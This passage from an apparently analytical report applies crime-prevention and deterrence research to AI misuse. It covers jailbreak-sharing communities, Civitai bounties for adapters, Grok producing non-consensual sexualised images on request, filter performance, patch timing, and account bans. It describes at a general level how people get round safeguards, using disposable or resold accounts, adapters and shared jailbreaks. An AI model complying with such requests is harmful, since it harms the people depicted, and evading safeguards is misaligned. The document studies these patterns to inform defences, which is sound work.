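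No published figures show how well the change worked. Bloomberg found that people on 4chan were still asking for sexual images of Swift on 30 January, and that at least one of them wanted a violent image. These requests show continuing demand, but Designer may have been refusing all of them by then. Testing the change properly would mean running the same prompts before and after it, as Shen and colleagues did with ChatGPT, and counting how many members moved to another tool, but nobody appears to have done either.

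Graphika studied these boards again two years later. *Abusing Athletes*, by López G., describes how 4chan users made sexual images of five female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics. This time they used adapters on models that ran on their own computers, so there was no provider's filter to get around. López G. attributes the change partly to stricter moderation of mainstream models and partly to wider access to AI tools.

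Her account fits the idea that tighter filters made commercial generators less useful for this purpose. It cannot isolate the effect of Microsoft's change, because over the same two years other companies also tightened their filters and open-weight models improved a great deal. It suggests that the people still making images in 2026 cared more about the images than about the contest.

### Paying for results on Civitai

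Civitai is a website where people share image models, adapters and the pictures they make with them. It had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. In autumn 2023 it introduced bounties. A user describes what they want, usually adds example images, and offers a reward in "Buzz", a site currency that costs a dollar per thousand. Other users submit entries, and the best one wins. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* found that many early bounties sought the likeness of a celebrity or influencer, almost always a woman. At least one targeted someone with no significant public presence online.

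*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Requesters had awarded 84.1% of them, so someone who offered a bounty could usually expect a result. Another 14.4% had expired, and the rest were still open.

Most of these bounties had little to do with abuse. About 30% asked for fictional characters. Ghosh and colleagues classed 43% of the bounties as "not safe for work" because Civitai had rated at least one of their example images R or higher. The R rating starts at partial nudity and graphic violence. Including bounties that mentioned explicit content only in their text raised the share to 48%. Sexual pictures of invented adults are generally legal, and Civitai allowed them.

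Most of the bounties (2,984, or 62%) were for an adapter, which can get around a model's restrictions, while only 1,475 were for images. Anyone with a copy of an adapter can use it to generate as many pictures as they like. Many of the bounties therefore paid for a reusable tool, although most of those tools had harmless uses.

Explicit bounties offered $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, for a total of about $27,300. Ghosh and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound because some requesters discussed paying additional entrants unofficially. Even so, six dollars is not much for making an adapter, so many entrants probably had other motives as well, such as practice or recognition. Since explicit bounties paid only slightly more, better pay is also unlikely to explain the growth in explicit requests, which passed half of the weekly total by September 2024.

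Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 bounties for images or adapters of real people, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were explicit, but that number understates the risk, because an adapter made from ordinary photographs of an actress can later produce sexual images of her. The researchers may also have missed some explicit requests. They used GPT-4.1 to find candidates for a person to check, but the model refused to process very explicit images, so it screened those bounties by title and description alone.

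The most active 20% of requesters posted 49% of explicit bounties, 53% of other bounties, and 56% of bounties involving real people, which is a modest concentration. The study did not measure how many people fulfilled the bounties, which would matter more for reducing the supply of adapters.

### How Civitai enforced its own rules

At first, Civitai allowed bounties for real people on certain conditions. A notice on some bounty pages limited submissions to work-safe images for non-commercial use and gave the person depicted a way to request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the non-explicit bounties for real people but on only 58.3% of the explicit ones.

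The notice was therefore missing most often from the bounties that most needed it, although the second percentage rests on only 24 bounties, ten of which lacked it. Roughly 43 non-explicit bounties also lacked it. Civitai does not explain publicly how it decides where to put the notice, so the gap could come from weak detection software or from requesters who did not disclose that their target was a real person.

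In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people, but some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper gives one total for the whole period, so it does not show how much the ban reduced new requests.

Other members occasionally objected. In one case, commenters questioned the ethics of a request, and the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. The commenters could not check this, and the woman had no procedure for confirming or denying her consent. In the terms of the crime triangle, the commenters were acting as handlers, but they had no power to stop the bounty.

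### When payment companies applied pressure

Civitai acted much more forcefully in 2025, when its income was at risk. In April, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* that the site was ending payments for content depicting real people and making that content harder to find. Civitai still lost its card processor the following month and announced that users could no longer buy Buzz by card from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

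On 22 May, Civitai said it would remove every model and image of a real person, even if the content was innocent. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the company had to make the change by a deadline that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cites the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had just signed. The company hoped to restore some of these models once it could verify consent.

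Criminologists call outsiders with this kind of leverage "super controllers", because they influence the people who control a place. The payment companies made it expensive for Civitai, the place manager, to keep hosting a category of content it had previously restricted only in part, without moderating any bounties themselves. The new laws may also have contributed, and the timing makes the two influences hard to separate, but Civitai attributed the deadline to the payment companies.

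Civitai's ban removed at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users on Discord organised an archive and put more than 5,000 of the models on another hosting site.

Much less is known about the effect on bounties. Ghosh and colleagues stopped collecting data almost four months before the ban, and no published count covers the period after it. The same rule had covered bounties since August 2024, before the ban extended it to the whole site, so the ban may have changed little for requesters. But users also lost the easiest way to buy the currency that paid for every bounty, so one would expect fewer bounties. No one has measured whether requesters began to pay makers privately.

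### Reputation as the reward

JailbreakChat's ranking by votes also worked as a simple form of reputation, since it rewarded people who wrote successful jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* uses those votes to simulate how jailbreaks spread, assuming that people would use each one in proportion to its net score. The assumption is plausible, but the simulation cannot show that high scores led to more use, because that link is built into it.

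*High risk, small platforms* (Oehmig, 2026) shows that 4chan members praise each other even though hardly anyone there uses a name. Oehmig collected 7,616 posts from December 2025 to early March 2026, using search terms such as "nudify". Members called the people who made sexual images "wizards", and the short form "wiz" appeared 777 times. Requesters addressed them as "Boss" or "Master", and some openly offered "praise and adoration" in return for an image. Her search terms selected posts about this activity, so the counts describe these discussions and not 4chan as a whole.

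For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board, beginning on 27 January 2026, and used software to identify 24,105 sexual AI images and videos. Private individuals were the targets of 56% of them. About 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, but 61 named accounts each posted at least five items. Together these accounts posted 4,981 items, or 21% of the total, and the most prolific posted 780.

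Makers who post under a name can build a following, and some made money from theirs. They put their Discord or Telegram contact details in their usernames or posts and offered private commissions, usually for a fee. The free images served as advertising. Cui and colleagues infer from such behaviour that recognition and money motivated these makers, but did not interview any of them.

A following also gave makers influence over whom the board targeted. Six of the ten most prolific accounts had started threads with their own rules. Some accepted only requests targeting private individuals, and one favoured requesters who disclosed the woman's name and their relationship to her. Requesters had reason to comply because demand far exceeded supply. Cui and colleagues matched only 22.6% of 16,876 requests to a response, but they think the true rate was higher because their face-matching software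 missed some replies.

Seventeen of the 61 makers also gave advice on hardware, prompts or training adapters, which others could use to start making images themselves. Cui and colleagues conclude that this makes the community self-sustaining. Their conclusion is reasonable but goes further than 41 days of data can show, because they did not trace whether anyone who read the advice later became a maker.

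Named makers were prominent, but almost four-fifths of the images and videos came from others. Most of that material presumably came from anonymous users, who can receive compliments on a post but can't build a reputation. Open-weight models dominated the board, and jailbreaks of general-purpose services were rare. Members mainly rewarded each other for the images, and seldom for skill at defeating a filter.

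### Whether rewards increase circumvention

Rewards and circumvention occur together in the cases so far, but this doesn't show that contests, bounties or votes cause more circumvention. A community that already has many skilled members is more likely to hold a contest, and a site that attracts people who want explicit adapters will receive bounties for them.

Cui and colleagues make the most direct causal claim. They found that requests peaked when the most prolific maker opened new threads, and they conclude that this maker's visible activity drove the requests. But the maker may have opened threads when the board was already busy, or requesters may have been saving their requests for someone they trusted to answer. If they were saving requests, the maker affected when people asked but not necessarily how much they asked for over the 41 days.

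No published study appears to have compared similar circumvention communities with and without rewards. The nearest good evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Between June and October 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026, *Good Question!*) randomly gave some new questions one or two anonymous upvotes and left others alone. They analysed 22,856 users, each with one question.

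| Activity within four weeks | No added upvote | One or two added upvotes | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

A second upvote made no further difference. The effect on asking had faded by twelve weeks, but the effect on answering remained. Upvotes also made questions more visible and so more likely to receive an answer, and people who had received help became more willing to give it. This seems to explain much of the increase in answering.

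The experiment shows that a trivial reward can cause people to contribute slightly more. Upvotes raised the share of users who answered a question by 2.1 percentage points, or about one more user for every 48 who received them. Larger gestures may have a larger effect. Wachs and colleagues cite earlier trials on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards raised editor retention by roughly 20%, and recognition from other editors raised productivity by 60%.

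It is hard to know how well these results apply to jailbreak communities. Stack Overflow gives users a public score, and one upvote raised it by two-thirds for the typical user in the trial. An anonymous compliment on 4chan has no such lasting effect. Someone who publishes a jailbreak also risks losing an account or a working technique, while a programmer who answers a question risks almost nothing. But JailbreakChat combined votes with visibility in much the same way as Stack Overflow, so a similar effect there would not be surprising.

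Wachs and colleagues review research finding that payment tends to crowd out the satisfaction of contributing for its own sake, whereas symbolic recognition can strengthen it. A bounty might therefore attract people who want the money but put off some hobbyists who would have done the same work for fun, so adding a reward does not necessarily increase total participation.

Researchers could not ethically repeat the upvote experiment with jailbreaks, since they would be promoting techniques that might help someone commit fraud or abuse. They could instead study occasions when a site changes its rewards for its own reasons. One example is Civitai's loss of card payments in May 2025. PixAI and TensorArt, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as similar sites without a formal bounty system, could serve as a comparison. Civitai's ban on depicting real people came in the same week, so the cleanest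 test would use adapters for invented characters, most of which the ban did not affect. If users made fewer of those on Civitai after its currency became harder to buy, but not on the other two sites, the bounties had probably been increasing production.

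## Making circumvention harder and techniques short-lived

Providers control how hard their models are to jailbreak and, to a large extent, how long a published technique keeps working, but not the praise and payment that people receive on other sites for a working jailbreak. In situational crime prevention, making models harder to jailbreak and making techniques stop working sooner both count as raising the effort required. Providers have five main ways to do this, which interfere with different steps in finding, copying and using a technique.

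| Measure | Step it interrupts | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Noticing a failure | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Filters on requests and answers | Testing a technique | Some wrong refusals, and a higher computing cost |
| Quick repair | Copying to other sites | Sudden changes in how the model behaves |
| Usage limits | Refining by trial and error | Waiting, or paying for more |
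| Identity-checked access | Use by strangers who copy the technique | Less privacy, more expense and delay |

These drawbacks matter because most people who use a model do not want to abuse it. Inconveniencing a million of them is not worthwhile if it only slows down a few hundred hobbyists, but it may be if it stops someone from making a weapon.

### Refusals and filters

A model that refuses more consistently gives members fewer failures to notice and build on, and it also stops people who would give up after a plain request fails. But training affects everything the model does. A model trained to be stricter about poisons may also refuse a nurse's question about overdoses. A separate filter is easier to aim at one subject, and the provider can update it without retraining the main model.

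Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published figures for its filters meant to stop people who want help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a much rarer and graver aim than a hobbyist's or a fraudster's. In Anthropic's automated tests of the first version, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

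*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses 3.5% of the computing the previous filters needed. A very small classifier monitors every exchange, and a larger one examines only those that look suspicious. If the previous filters still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new ones add about 0.8%. The new filters refused 0.05% of real requests.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for this system, defined in this test as a technique that gets a model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Universal jailbreaks are the most useful kind to share because one post works for every reader, whatever they want to ask. If each question needs its own technique, members have much less to copy from each other. A technique that works on only one of the eight questions could still lead to serious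 harm if it reached the wrong person.

Even if a filter refuses only 0.05% of requests, nearly all of the people it refuses may be innocent. Suppose that one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon. Out of a million requests, 10 are dangerous and the filter refuses 500, so at least 490 of the refusals are mistakes. Many of those probably affect chemists, biology students and others who work on related subjects. A provider can defend that ratio when the alternative is a mass killing, but it would be harder to defend for obscene poems. The refusals also add up as a provider covers more subjects. Twenty such filters could refuse as many as 1% of all requests.

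### Repair and usage limits

Every filter misses something, so providers also fix weaknesses after they learn of them. One update to ChatGPT in late 2023 disabled most of the well-known jailbreaks. Fixes work best against widely shared techniques, which providers can easily find, and do little against those that members keep in private channels.

The main risk of a hasty repair is blocking harmless requests that resemble the old jailbreak. Businesses that have built products on a model can find that their carefully written prompts no longer work as they did.

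Repair also depends on the provider controlling the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot change their copies, so a jailbreak for that version may work indefinitely.

Usage limits slow down members who are still adapting a technique. Someone who needs ten attempts can finish in an afternoon on an unlimited account, but needs four days if the provider allows three attempts a day. Limits do much less to stop people who copy the finished technique, since those people may need only one attempt, but they do restrict heavy use, such as producing thousands of scam messages. Resold accounts weaken this measure. In the Cambridge study of cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues found that many users reached their limits very quickly and looked for cheap premium accounts. Limits also make honest heavy users wait or pay.

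### Identity checks for sensitive work

Cybersecurity is difficult for filters because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. Someone who asks whether a server has a certain weakness may be planning to fix it or to exploit it. OpenAI addresses this with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

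The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity verification. In April, OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the checks for individuals include government ID, and that anyone who does not meet the programme's security requirements returns to standard access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* adds that individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is logging in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

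This arrangement makes some shared techniques useless to most people who read about them. A prompt that works on a verified account may fail on an ordinary one, and readers cannot copy the verification. The security key makes it harder to use a stolen or borrowed login. Verified users also know that OpenAI can trace misuse to a real person, so the programme raises the risk of being caught as well as the effort required.

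The checks establish who someone is but reveal much less about what they intend. OpenAI requires that requests concern systems the user owns or has permission to test, but this is often hard to confirm from a conversation. The checks also reduce privacy and cost money. A hospital's security team will probably accept this, but a student without a suitable ID or a researcher who works under a pseudonym may not be able to. In return, defenders who pass should get fewer refusals in their lawful work. There is little public evidence so far on how much misuse the programme prevents.

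### Why working life matters

The benefit of a quick repair is larger than it may seem. Suppose that 10 people a day adopt a newly published technique, and that each of them uses it once a day until it fails. After T days, 10 × T people have adopted it. The first of them have used it for T days and the latest have only just begun, so the average is T/2 days. Total use is therefore

10T × T/2 = 5T² user-days

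One of the most effective jailbreaks of 2023 stayed online for more than 240 days. If ten people a day adopted a technique and each used it daily until it was fixed, total use would be about 5 × 240² = 288,000 user-days after 240 days and 5 × 5² = 125 after five. Making the working life 48 times shorter reduces use 2,304-fold, because an early fix prevents later adoption and also stops existing users sooner.

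Making techniques short-lived may reduce their use even further, because they take time to spread. In 2023, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to get from Reddit or Discord to prompt-sharing websites. Most jailbreaks that stopped working after five days would never have reached the larger audience on those websites.

However, the formula covers only one technique, and members look for a replacement when that technique fails. If each replacement starts with no users, 48 techniques lasting five days each would produce 48 × 125 = 6,000 user-days over the same 240 days, about 2% of the original total. But if everyone switches to a new technique as soon as the old one fails, total use returns to 288,000 user-days, and the repairs do not reduce it at all.

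The real effect is probably between these extremes. If all users return for each replacement but have to wait ten days for it, they have a working technique only a third of the time, and total use falls by about two-thirds. Quick repair therefore reduces use much more when good filters make replacements hard to find.

### Complaints on cybercrime forums

The Cambridge study offers some evidence that this is now happening to cybercriminals. Hughes and colleagues closely read about 3,200 of their 97,895 AI-related threads, which date from November 2022 to December 2025. They chose 300 at random and another 300 through a sample stratified by topic, and used a language model to identify the remaining 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding.

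In the first two years, developers advertised "Dark AI" products on most of the major forums, supposedly models without safeguards and often with extra training on criminal material. Many members asked for free access, but few described doing anything useful with the products. In 2024, people who said they had developed one of them admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Interest then moved mostly to jailbreaking mainstream models.

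Members had some early success with this, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were increasingly hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some began to share established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which no provider could patch. Those models were slower and generally much less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are "useful and effective" in adding friction for novices who want to use AI for cybercrime at scale. A safeguard may be fairly easy to get past once, but having to do it again every week makes it difficult to build a business on the result. Hughes and colleagues do not think safeguards can deter motivated attackers.

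This conclusion carries some weight because it comes from critics of AI hype. Hughes and colleagues describe scenarios of AI taking control of critical infrastructure as science fiction, and their main advice to policymakers is "don't panic". They acknowledge that praise for safeguards may seem odd in a critical paper.

Hughes and colleagues also point to the trade in sexual images of real women. In 2023, one forum member offered to make nude images of any woman for a dollar each, or $75 for 90. Few people would pay for this if they could easily do it themselves, so the service suggests that safeguards had created a barrier for unskilled users. They propose tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. A rising price would suggest that making the images had become harder, although it could also mean that demand had grown.

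The evidence on how long techniques keep working is weaker than the size of the archive suggests. Hughes and colleagues did not count the complaints or measure how long any technique lasted, so "a few days or a week" is their summary of what members reported. About four-fifths of the threads they read closely came from the sample on AI-assisted coding, which was not designed to find discussions of jailbreaks. The study also shares the usual limits of forum research: members may discuss techniques they never use, skilled fraudsters may keep quiet, and invitation-only groups are missing from the data.

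It is also unclear how much crime the safeguards prevented. Novices reported little success even with the Dark AI products, which were supposed to have no safeguards, and experienced programmers mostly wanted ordinary coding help that needed no jailbreak. For malware, the models' limited usefulness may therefore have held novices back more than the safeguards did. That could have changed since the main collection ended in December 2025, because models have become far more capable and AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026. If novices can now do more with a successful jailbreak, the same friction prevents more harm, but they also have a stronger reason to put up with it.

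### Grok's image tool, where abuse took almost no effort

Events on X in the winter of 2025–26 show that many people will misuse a tool when they need no special technique to do so. X users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter it. Grok's account then posted the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some did the same with pictures of children. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, stresses that simple, direct requests were enough.

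The feature was free within daily limits, and the photographs were already on the site. In the rational-choice formula, the chance of success was high and the effort was close to zero, so even a whim could make an attempt worthwhile.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. The reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

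The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that also covered men and children, and put the figure at just over three million. It estimated that more than 23,000 of these showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum, but the group extrapolated it from 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

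Researchers found about 24,000 sexual AI images and videos in 41 days on the 4chan board where makers use adapters on their own computers. Grok's account produced that many sexualised images of women roughly every three hours. The comparison is imperfect because the 4chan material was generally more explicit and many of Grok's images showed women in swimwear. Still, such a wide gap suggests that most people who used Grok this way would not have learned to train an adapter.

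Users could already edit images with Grok before 31 December, so ease alone does not explain the fourteenfold increase after that date. Musk's post and the publicity that followed also contributed a lot.

### What changed after X's restrictions

On 8 or 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app remained free. On 14 January, X announced that it had also blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

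Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined what was still getting through a month later. They sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed the 50,041 that included a Grok-generated image they could still retrieve. A model flagged 2,643 of these, and one researcher reviewed every flagged conversation. In 1,526 of them, a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and received it. In 57 of those cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

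| Dates | Source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Conger and colleagues | All images posted by Grok's account | 311,762 |
| 31 December–8 January | Conger and colleagues | All images posted by Grok's account | More than 4.4 million |
| 25 December–1 January | AI Forensics | Share of images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Share of images showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
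| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Share of image conversations producing an intimate image of a real person on request | 2.9–3.1% |

The three percentages do not establish a steady fall from 53% to 3%, because the studies counted different things. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, including invented people and people who had asked for the picture themselves, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

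The two figures from AI Forensics are the best before-and-after comparison because they use the same measure on the same account. They leave little doubt that sexualised images became a much smaller share of what Grok posted. Conger and colleagues report that the total number of images also fell significantly after the first restriction, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen more steeply than their share.

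It is harder to say which restriction was responsible. AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January, when the paywall was several days old but X was only just announcing the block on revealing clothing. X may have switched on the block before announcing it, as AI Forensics seems to assume when it credits "some safeguards". Alternatively, paying subscribers may have wanted different pictures from everyone else. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Public anger, several government investigations and fading novelty could also have reduced demand during those two weeks. To test the effect of each restriction separately, X would have had to introduce them at different times for different groups of users.

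These counts also cover only Grok's public account. The restrictions did not apply to its app or website, where AI Forensics found much more explicit material. Nobody has published how many people moved there from X.

Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced its new limits, as Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and often told Grok that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, a drop small enough to be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. These refusals show that a provider can stop plain requests of this kind, which were the main problem on X, though they don't show that those models could withstand a jailbreak.

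Some of the abuse continued for months. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found explicit images of celebrities among the public creations of Grok's image generator. xAI removed the images WIRED identified.

Fontana and colleagues recommend that filters judge the whole conversation, including the original photograph, because a request can look innocent from its wording alone. Their data also suggest targeting the most active users, since nine of the 839 users were responsible for about 310 of the 1,526 cases, or a fifth. X had restricted the feature to subscribers, so these nine were presumably paying customers whose accounts it could identify and close.

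## Account bans, warnings and legal action

Closing the accounts of Grok's most persistent abusers would have removed some of the abusive images on X without any change to the model, at least until those users opened new accounts. Such measures make a technique riskier to use but don't stop it from working. A provider can also warn users, report them to other companies or the police, or sue them.

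Bans, warnings and legal action deter people only if they expect the provider to catch them and would mind if it did. An anonymous user with a spare account may not expect to be caught, or care about it.

### Looking across conversations

A provider has to look at many conversations together to catch a persistent user. Software can score each conversation and add up the scores for each account, which separates an account that sends one strange request from an account that sends forty versions of it. Staff can then review the worst cases. The provider can also look for accounts that share a payment card or device, since one person may be using several of them.

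Providers usually respond with a warning, a temporary suspension or a permanent ban. They can also share signals with each other, so that a user banned by one company attracts attention at the next. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses.

For the most serious material, the law dictates some of these decisions. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. In the UK, certain services must now report it to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. That duty covers services where users share content with each other, so it applies more clearly to a forum than to a private chat with a model. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026),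 a UK government press release from November, adds that platforms must remove users as soon as they share such material.

Providers publish some results of their detection work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company spent ten days tracing the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

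These reports show that providers can find organised misuse, but a count of closed accounts gives little information about what their owners did next. In one discouraging case from OpenAI's June 2025 report, a Russian-speaking malware developer used a series of disposable accounts and abandoned each after a single conversation, so a ban would have done little to hinder the developer.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

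Research on deterrence, the prevention of crime through the threat of punishment, distinguishes how certain, severe and quick a punishment is. Daniel Nagin's chapter *Deterrence*, which builds on his influential 2013 review, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, summarized the 2013 review in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls certainty "vastly more powerful".

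The evidence against severity as a deterrent comes from studies of sudden changes in the likely sentence. Offenders in Florida faced much harsher courts when they turned 18, but their offending hardly changed. In a national US survey, young men who reached the age of adult jurisdiction thought their chance of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, yet they did not report committing fewer crimes. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. California's "three strikes" law did have some effect. People with two strikes, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. Nagin notes that the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit.

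A randomised trial on unpaid court fines found a much larger effect from a mild but credible threat. More people paid when they faced a high chance of even a short time in jail. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that they named it after the cells rather than certainty, because a certain consequence deters people only if it is unpleasant enough.

He also breaks certainty down into a chain of probabilities. Suppose a provider notices half of its persistent abusers, can identify a tenth of those by name, and gets the police to act on a tenth of the names. The chance of a ban is up to 50%, but the chance of police action is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 200. A longer prison sentence would be unlikely to deter someone facing those odds.

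Researchers agree less about the speed of punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks it behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin thinks its effect is unclear even in theory, since some people would rather get it over with. An immediate ban also has a drawback for the provider, because it shows the user, and anyone the user tells, which message caused it. A delayed ban reveals less but gives the user more time to do harm.

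### When a banned account is cheap to replace

The hypothetical user from the rational-choice formula had an expected gain of 5 from an attempt and spent 2 on effort, which left 3 before any penalty. Losing the account cost 20. If the user receives the output before the provider acts, a ban deters them only when

chance of detection × cost of losing the account > 3

The cheaper the account is to replace, the more often the provider has to catch the user.

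| Cost of losing the account | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 20 | More than 15% |
| 6 | More than 50% |
| 4 | More than 75% |
| 3 or less | No chance is high enough |

A user in the last row would carry on even if every attempt ended in a ban, which limits what a provider can achieve by improving detection alone. Nagin draws the same qualification from the trial on fines.

Several things reduce what users lose from a ban, moving them towards the bottom of the table. Someone whose account has been closed can buy a cheap premium account on a cybercrime forum. Community members also explain how to carry on after a ban, as some far-right users did. Someone using a stolen account loses even less, because the rightful customer is suspended and may also receive the bill.

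Bans therefore harm some users more than others, and often the wrong ones. A hobbyist or an annoyed novelist may lose two years of work along with their only account, while a fraudster who buys accounts in bulk treats bans as a business expense. An identity check like the one OpenAI requires for sensitive security work would make a ban more serious for both, but it would also require many harmless users to hand over their documents.

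Bans can still hurt a business by raising its expenses. If a replacement account costs $10 and lasts for 20 successful images, each image costs 50 cents, but if better detection ends the account after two images, each costs $5. The forum member who was selling fake nude images for a dollar each in 2023 could have made a profit at 50 cents an image but not at $5. Bans can have this effect even on sellers who don't fear them, and the provider can increase it by linking replacement accounts to the old one more quickly.

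Nagin suggests another reason why bans may deter pseudonymous users less than arrest deters ordinary offenders. Much of what people fear about arrest is the reaction of family, friends and employers. When a pseudonymous user's account is closed, nobody in their offline life hears about it, and other members of the online community may sympathise.

Secret detection deters few people. Some cybercriminals suspect that providers are watching, though, judging by the warnings that Dupont and colleagues found on forums. Nobody has measured whether such warnings make members attempt less, switch providers or take more care.

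### Trials of warnings

Warnings are an easy way to make detection more visible. The evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for bans because researchers have tested warnings on several kinds of online offending.

*Restrictive deterrent effects of a warning banner in an attacked computer system* (David Maimon and colleagues, 2014) reported two of the experiments with decoy computers. The first used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave at once. Across all the experiments that NSCR reviewed, results were mixed for repeat intrusions and for the number of commands that intruders typed.

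Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested people who were much less committed. They built a fitness website with an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which claims to show performers who have only just turned 18. They randomly assigned 419 people who clicked on it either to go straight to the entrance of the supposed pornography site or to see one of several warnings first. Some warnings mentioned harm, and others the law or the tracing of visitors. NSCR reports that the deterrent messages halved access to the site. This is much larger than any effect the banners had on the number of intrusions, perhaps because these visitors had not yet done anything and had no work to lose by leaving.

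The closest real-world example to warnings on an AI chatbot is reThink, which two British child-protection charities developed with Pornhub. From March 2022, UK users who searched the site for terms associated with child abuse saw a warning and a chatbot that offered confidential help. University of Tasmania researchers found that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times over about 18 months. In 82% of the sessions with a warning, the user did not search for such material again. Only 490 users clicked through to a charity's website, about one for every 5,700 appearances.

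Searches for abuse material also fell during the evaluation, but there was no randomly chosen group of users who saw neither the warning nor the chatbot. Some of the 82% would have given up anyway, since the searches returned no videos. The evaluation also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the warning's.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examines attempts to reduce the use of "booters", websites that sell attacks which knock a person or a website offline. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements that told young people searching for these services that such attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while attacks on US targets continued to rise. The comparison with the US strengthens the evidence that the advertisements worked, although other differences between the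 two countries could have contributed. The study also found that highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks.

### Whether a warning would work in a chatbot

No published trial appears to have tested deterrent warnings inside an AI service. Each of the existing trials only partly resembles that situation.

| Trial | Main similarity to a chatbot | Main difference |
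|---|---|---|
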